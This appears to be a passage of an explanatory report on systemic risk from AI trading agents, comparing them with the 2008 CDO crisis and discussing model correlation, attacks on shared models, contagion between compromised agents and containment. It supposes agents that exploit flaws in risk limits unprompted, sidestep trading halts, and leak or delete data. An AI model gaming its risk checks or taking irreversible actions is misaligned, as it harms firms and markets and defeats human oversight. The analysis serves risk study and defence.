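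Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, looked for the effect of AI in the holdings that 10,957 US investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. They estimated that the signals of AI-using managers had a correlation of about 0.60. In their model, r is the strength of the feedback between AI trading and prices, and this feedback multiplies extreme losses by 1/(1 − r). With r between 0.15 and 0.35, those losses are 18% to 54% larger than they would be without the feedback.

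Meng and Chen used real holdings, but they derived the amplification from their model rather than observing it in a crash. They also inferred how widely managers used AI partly from how similar the managers' holdings had become. Holdings can converge for other reasons, such as the popularity of index funds, so the estimate may overstate AI's role. Most of the period they studied was before firms could use language models as agents.

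### How AI agents differ from the models of 2008

In 2008 a person approved nearly every purchase of a CDO tranche, whereas an AI agent can act on a wrong estimate without anyone's approval. Firms may abandon a rule that keeps people in charge, because doing so lets them act faster than their competitors. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) argues that even a purely advisory AI system ends up making the decision once people have come to depend on its advice. US bank regulators' new guidance on model risk excludes agentic AI.

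Trust in an AI system will probably rest on how it performs in normal conditions. Danielsson and Uthemann note that a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and that each crisis differs in its details. An AI system can therefore have an excellent record on routine decisions and still be least reliable in a crisis, when its decisions matter most. The subprime record, built up over years of rising house prices, misled the rating agencies in much the same way.

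A shared model also gives attackers more reason to look for flaws. Nagaraj and Lee show that if an attack works on every agent that uses a model, the attacker's reward grows with the number of agents while the effort of finding the flaw stays the same. CDO builders had a similar advantage, since a method for getting risky bonds past a rating test worked on one deal after another. An agent told to maximize yield within a risk limit could find such flaws without anyone asking it to, as the optimization programs of 2006 did.

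Some differences make AI errors less dangerous. A provider can correct a faulty model for all its customers at once, whereas by 2006 investors had already borrowed money to buy bonds with wrong ratings. Finance also has defences developed in earlier crises. Exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, banks hold capital against losses, and central banks lend to firms that run out of cash.

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that trading halts will work as well against agents that can anticipate them and move to other markets. They recommend central-bank lending that starts automatically, because a crisis may be over before a committee can meet. If agents know that the central bank will step in once prices fall by a certain amount, they gain nothing from a strategy that pays only if prices fall further. But banks may take more risk if they can count on this support.

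Most other settings have no equivalent of these defences. Capital works because a dollar held in reserve can cover a dollar lost. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing comparable can make up for an agent leaking medical records or deleting a company's data. They prove that when harm cannot be undone, only prevention helps, not checks after the action. The proof assumes that a reviewer cannot stop the action in time, and they accept that the result is weaker if a reviewer sometimes can.

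On the other hand, most other settings also lack the overnight debt that multiplied the losses in 2008, so an error there would have to do most of its damage directly or spread between agents through shared tools and messages.

Nagaraj and Lee treat that spread like an epidemic. If each compromised agent passes the fault to fewer than one other agent on average, the outbreak dies out. If each passes it to two on average, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the agents. Dividing the agents into 16 isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 5% of all agents. The division would not limit the damage from a faulty update to a model that all 16 groups use, because the update reaches every group at once.
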